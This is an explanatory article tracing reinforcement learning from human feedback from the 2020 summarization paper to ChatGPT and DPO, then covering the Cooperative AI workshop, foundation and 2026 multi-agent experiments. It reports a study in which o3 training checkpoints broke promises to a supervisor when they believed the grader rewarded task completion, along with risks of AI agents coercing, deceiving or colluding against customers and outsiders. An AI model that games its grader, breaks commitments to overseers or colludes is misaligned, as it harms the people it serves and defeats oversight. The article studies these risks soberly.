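Training the larger policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, and collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time. For a fair baseline, the team would have had to spend as much on high-quality reference summaries and fine-tune a model on those, which it could not afford. The paper therefore shows that human comparisons made the models much better, but not that they were the best use of the money.

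In their broader impact statement, Stiennon and colleagues warned that the same method could train models to manipulate people or make them dependent on the technology. They said researchers should not be the only ones to define good behavior when people disagree about it, and recommended hiring labelers from the groups that a system will affect. In an optional survey that 21 of their own labelers answered, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

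NeurIPS accepted *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) even though the meta-reviewer wrote that it "essentially has little technical novelty". The meta-reviewer praised the strong results at scale and expected the dataset to be useful to others. NeurIPS also published the four individual reviews, which are similar. One reviewer found nothing "novel" in the paper but was convinced by the experiments, and complained that few researchers could afford to build such a system. Another raised the score from 2 to 6 after reading the authors' response and admitted to having "completely underestimated this work".

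That reviewer had also asked for a direct comparison with the 2019 models, and its absence is the paper's most important gap. The new team used larger models, better-supervised labelers and batches of labels instead of a continuous stream, and it started from a supervised model. Because the team made these changes together, readers can't tell which mattered most. Ziegler and colleagues had already found that starting from a supervised model cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit from 71% to 6%, but the resulting summaries were often inaccurate and labelers liked them less than the copied ones.

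The 2019 paper already used the reward model, the KL penalty and PPO, but its results left real doubt about whether the method worked on a language task that people care about. The 2020 paper removed most of that doubt, and it is fair to call it a milestone for that reason, though not for introducing a new idea.

### From summaries to ChatGPT and o3

OpenAI soon applied the method to a wide range of instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, and cited both the 2017 and 2020 papers for the method. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 had examples in its prompt.

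ChatGPT followed later that year. OpenAI said it used the same training method, with small changes in data collection. Trainers ranked several replies, a reward model learned from the rankings, and OpenAI used PPO to train the chatbot. The bias toward length persisted. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy, and blamed overoptimization and trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

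In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues simplified the method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separately trained reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) includes it in a short survey of several such methods. DPO relies on a fact that Ziegler and colleagues had already used: for any reward r, the ideal policy is proportional to π_SFT × e^(r/β). Solving for r gives β log(π/π_SFT) plus a constant for each post. DPO puts this expression into the reward model's loss, where the constant cancels out, and so trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

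Reinforcement learning against an automated score is still central in 2026, and leading companies are doing far more of it. The score can come from a reward model or another grader, such as a program that checks whether code works. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied what such training does to a model's aims. They took checkpoints, or saved stages, from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that wanted the task finished. Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

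The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The description of the grader therefore had a much larger effect on the later checkpoint. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages do not show how often the released o3 would break a promise.

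This gap between reward and intent is harder to notice than the one in 2020, where anyone can see that the summary about the fridge is bad. A model that follows its beliefs about the grader behaves as its developers want whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish it from a model that shares their aims. Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training would solve the problem, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards still scores highly, leaving training nothing to correct.

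## The first Cooperative AI workshop

On December 12, the last day of the conference, nine researchers ran a workshop on how AI systems can work together when they act for people who want different things. They called the subject Cooperative AI. It also covers cooperation between machines and people, and AI tools that help people cooperate with each other.

The organizers were Thore Graepel, Yoram Bachrach and Kate Larson of DeepMind, Allan Dafoe of the University of Oxford, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Vincent Conitzer (now at Carnegie Mellon University) and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote both OpenAI papers described above.

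NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI* (2020) lists a program of about seven and a half hours. Speakers recorded their talks in advance and answered questions live. Peter Stone of the University of Texas spoke about agents that must join a team without planning together first, and James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, compared playing a game well with designing a better one. Hadfield spoke on social norms, Kraus on collaboration between agents and people, and William Isaac of DeepMind on fairness. A poster session and a panel followed.

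The organizers accepted 26 papers, and the four that won awards also got short talks. One was about agents that coordinate by inferring what their partners are doing, and another about agents that learn by watching others. Other papers covered bidding in bridge, the board game Diplomacy and the design of fair voting rules. Authors could also publish their work elsewhere. Andrea Celli and colleagues, for example, presented research that had just won one of the main conference's three best paper awards.

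### Beyond chess and Go

Graepel and Dafoe gave the opening talk, which shared its title with a long paper written for the workshop, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). In it, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues pointed out that many of the best-known successes in research on interacting agents came in games such as chess, Go and two-player poker. These games are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. They suit researchers because each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does.

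Dafoe and colleagues argued that pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players share some interest. Adding a third player usually creates a chance to cooperate, if only because two can team up against the third. Yet when machine learning papers cited work on multi-agent situations, around 10–15% of those citations were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

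The count of games is weaker evidence than it looks because it weights every game equally, no matter how often people face it. The citation figures come from a rough keyword search, and even 15% is a small minority. The paper's everyday examples are more persuasive. Drivers in heavy traffic and governments preparing for a pandemic have partly opposed interests, but they all lose if they cannot agree.

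Researchers in game theory, economics, biology and several branches of AI already studied cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues described creating a separate field as a bet that these groups would achieve more with a common goal and vocabulary. They also wanted to start early, because bad conventions could be hard to change once AI systems are used throughout society.

### Four capabilities

The paper organizes the field around four capabilities. An agent has **understanding** if it takes into account the consequences of its actions, what others are likely to do, and the beliefs and preferences behind their behavior. One research problem is building machines that can predict what people will do. Self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles have struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves in subtle ways such as inching forward at an intersection.

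**Communication** means sharing information explicitly, and requires signals that both sides can interpret. Machines that learn together can invent their own codes, but these usually lack basic features of human language, such as combining words to make new meanings. Researchers therefore need ways to develop a language that people and machines can share. Honesty is a harder problem, because agents with conflicting interests have reason to mislead each other and may come to ignore each other's messages entirely.

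Even agents that understand each other perfectly can fail to cooperate if neither trusts the other to keep an agreement. **Commitment** is the ability to make promises or threats that others can believe. An agent can make them believable by staking its reputation, letting a trusted third party decide, signing a contract, or using software or hardware that carries them out automatically. Dafoe and colleagues wanted researchers to develop formal languages for writing such commitments and algorithms for choosing good ones.

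**Institutions** are the rules, norms and conventions that shape how a group interacts, from driving on one side of the road to courts and elections. In one line of research, people would specify what an institution should achieve and an AI system would design it. The result might work better than a familiar voting system but be less acceptable, because people may value a simple system they can understand.

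### A promise and a threat

The prisoner's dilemma shows why commitment matters. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the table, A's points come first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and likewise for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated. Talking doesn't help, because each would still gain by breaking a promise to cooperate.

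Now suppose A can make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if B does. B can no longer get 5, because A will not cooperate with a defector. B now gets 3 for cooperating or 1 for defecting, so B cooperates. This also raises A's result from 1 to 3. The promise has to be conditional, because if A simply promised to cooperate, B would defect and take 5, leaving A with nothing.

Players can also use binding commitments to make threats. Suppose they can transfer points, and A commits to defect unless B cooperates and hands over 1.5 points. B gets 1.5 by complying and at most 1 by refusing, so B complies and A gets 4.5. B is still slightly better off than if both had defected, but A has taken most of the gain.

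In other games, a threat can be more destructive. In Chicken, two drivers race toward each other. Dafoe and colleagues give each driver 1 point if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. A driver who visibly cannot turn forces the other to swerve and gets 1.5. But if both simultaneously commit to going straight, they crash.

Dafoe and colleagues discussed this risk of coercion at length. The risk also comes with understanding, which can reveal a victim's weaknesses, and with communication, since an agent that learns to sound honest can deceive more easily. A second danger is exclusion, where cooperation helps a group's members and harms everyone else, as when criminals use online reputation systems to find reliable partners. Collusion is a related danger. Companies' pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high without an explicit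 agreement, and customers would lose the benefits of competition.

They replied with the hypothesis that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative ability probably do more good than harm. They argued that cooperation by definition benefits the people who take part, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, much as training every chess player would leave their relative strength unchanged. They also pointed to the long-term growth of cooperative groups, from single cells to large states.

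The second argument depends heavily on the words "widely shared". If one company or government gets much better at making threats, nothing cancels its advantage. Nuclear deterrence, which the paper uses as an example, is also a risky model, because a single failure could outweigh decades of success. Dafoe and colleagues treated the net effect as an open question and proposed research on abilities that help cooperation more than coercion. The ability to make contracts may be one example, since contracts bind only those who agree to them, whereas anyone can make a threat alone.

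### One system or many

AI alignment, in the paper's sense, means giving a system the goals that the person it serves intends. Dafoe and colleagues called this a "vertical" problem because the person's preferences take priority over the machine's. Cooperative AI mainly concerns "horizontal" problems between two or more people or organizations whose preferences all count. Research in this area takes those preferences as given and looks for agreements that benefit everyone involved.

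Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, gave an example of why solving the first problem might not solve the second. Two AI agents each provide half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half, and people want its quality to be high. Each agent wants this too, but the one that chooses the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4, split if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so the other wants to drop to 5, and so on. The only stable outcome is for both to choose 0.

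A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, so these agents are not very well aligned. But the same bonus produces the same collapse on a scale of 0 to 1,000, where it is a tiny part of what each agent cares about, so even nearly perfect alignment of each agent does not guarantee a good result for the group.

Skeptics in alignment research accept that better cooperation would be valuable but question whether it should be a priority. They think most scenarios in which interactions among many AI systems lead to disaster also involve systems that do not do what their users want, so aligning each system better would prevent most of the harm. They also expect well-aligned systems to face much the same coordination problems as people, so improving human institutions may be more useful than studying groups of artificial agents. Defenders of the field reply that companies will deploy systems once they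 are reliable enough to give their owners an advantage, and that this level of reliability may not be enough to keep competition between the systems safe.

Software also has options that people do not. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program for the prisoner's dilemma that can read its opponent's code. It cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its choice. Two copies of this program always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. With the payoffs above, a program that always defects would average only 1.04 points against it, compared with 3 for cooperating. The program puts A's conditional promise into code that the other player can read, and no person could be that transparent.

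These arguments justify some separate research, because aligning each system does not settle how systems with different users should bargain or which promises they can trust. But the arguments don't show how much research is needed. If current systems often fail to do what a single user wants, the skeptics may still be right that most researchers should work on that problem first.

### The foundation and the 2026 experiments

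In May 2021, six of the nine organizers published a comment in *Nature* subtitled "machines must learn to find common ground". They complained that AI research had long been "steeped in a kind of methodological individualism", according to an extract in The Living Library's *Cooperative AI*. They also called for research on cooperative games, norms and social tools, according to the University of Waterloo, where Larson is a professor.

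The comment also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, which began with a $15 million pledge from a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz and Graepel are among its trustees. The foundation pays for research grants and PhD fellowships and organizes seminars. To deal with the risk of coercion, it aims to fund work that advances cooperative abilities faster than abilities equally useful for deception or threats. This aim is sensible but hard to apply to commitment, because the same commitment device can be used for cooperation or for threats.

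The foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), divides failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict between agents with different goals; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people do not want them to. It also lists seven factors that can cause such failures, including private information, feedback loops, security weaknesses and the lack of credible commitments. It criticizes developers for testing AI systems in isolation even though they will soon interact with each other.

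In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test on six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a small version of the quality game above, a trust game and a three-player game about paying for a shared good. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points. They then added mechanisms that could make cooperation worthwhile and tried every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions.

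The table shows the average result on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). For the last column, the team simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with longer histories | Partners change, and players also see the records of past partners' partners | 23% | Not measured |
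| Reputation | Partners change, and players see each other's recent record | 32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | The same players meet again | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a known plan choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. With contracts, the models proposed the terms themselves, voted on them and decided whether to accept the winning proposal. In theory, rational players can sustain full cooperation under repetition, mediation, contracts and reputation with longer histories. They can also all keep defecting, so the theory does not predict which mechanism will work best in practice. Surprisingly, longer histories made reputation less effective, and the team suspects that the models handle so much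 information badly.

The researchers had told the models to be selfish, so the 7% does not show how these models treat people in ordinary use. The 80% depends on contracts that the software enforced perfectly. Agents working for different companies would need someone to enforce their agreements, so institutions matter as much as the models' abilities. Tewolde and colleagues also warned that agents could use these mechanisms to collude against outsiders.

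In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied how agents write such agreements. Two copies of a model cross a four-by-four board, giving up a colored chip for each square, and usually need chips from each other to reach the goal. They can promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but can also break that promise. The researchers compared contracts that a program enforces with ones in ordinary language, which another model interprets at every move. Contracts could produce better results than ordinary trading. Without contracts, the models did poorly on boards where only one player needed help, because the other had little reason to give it.
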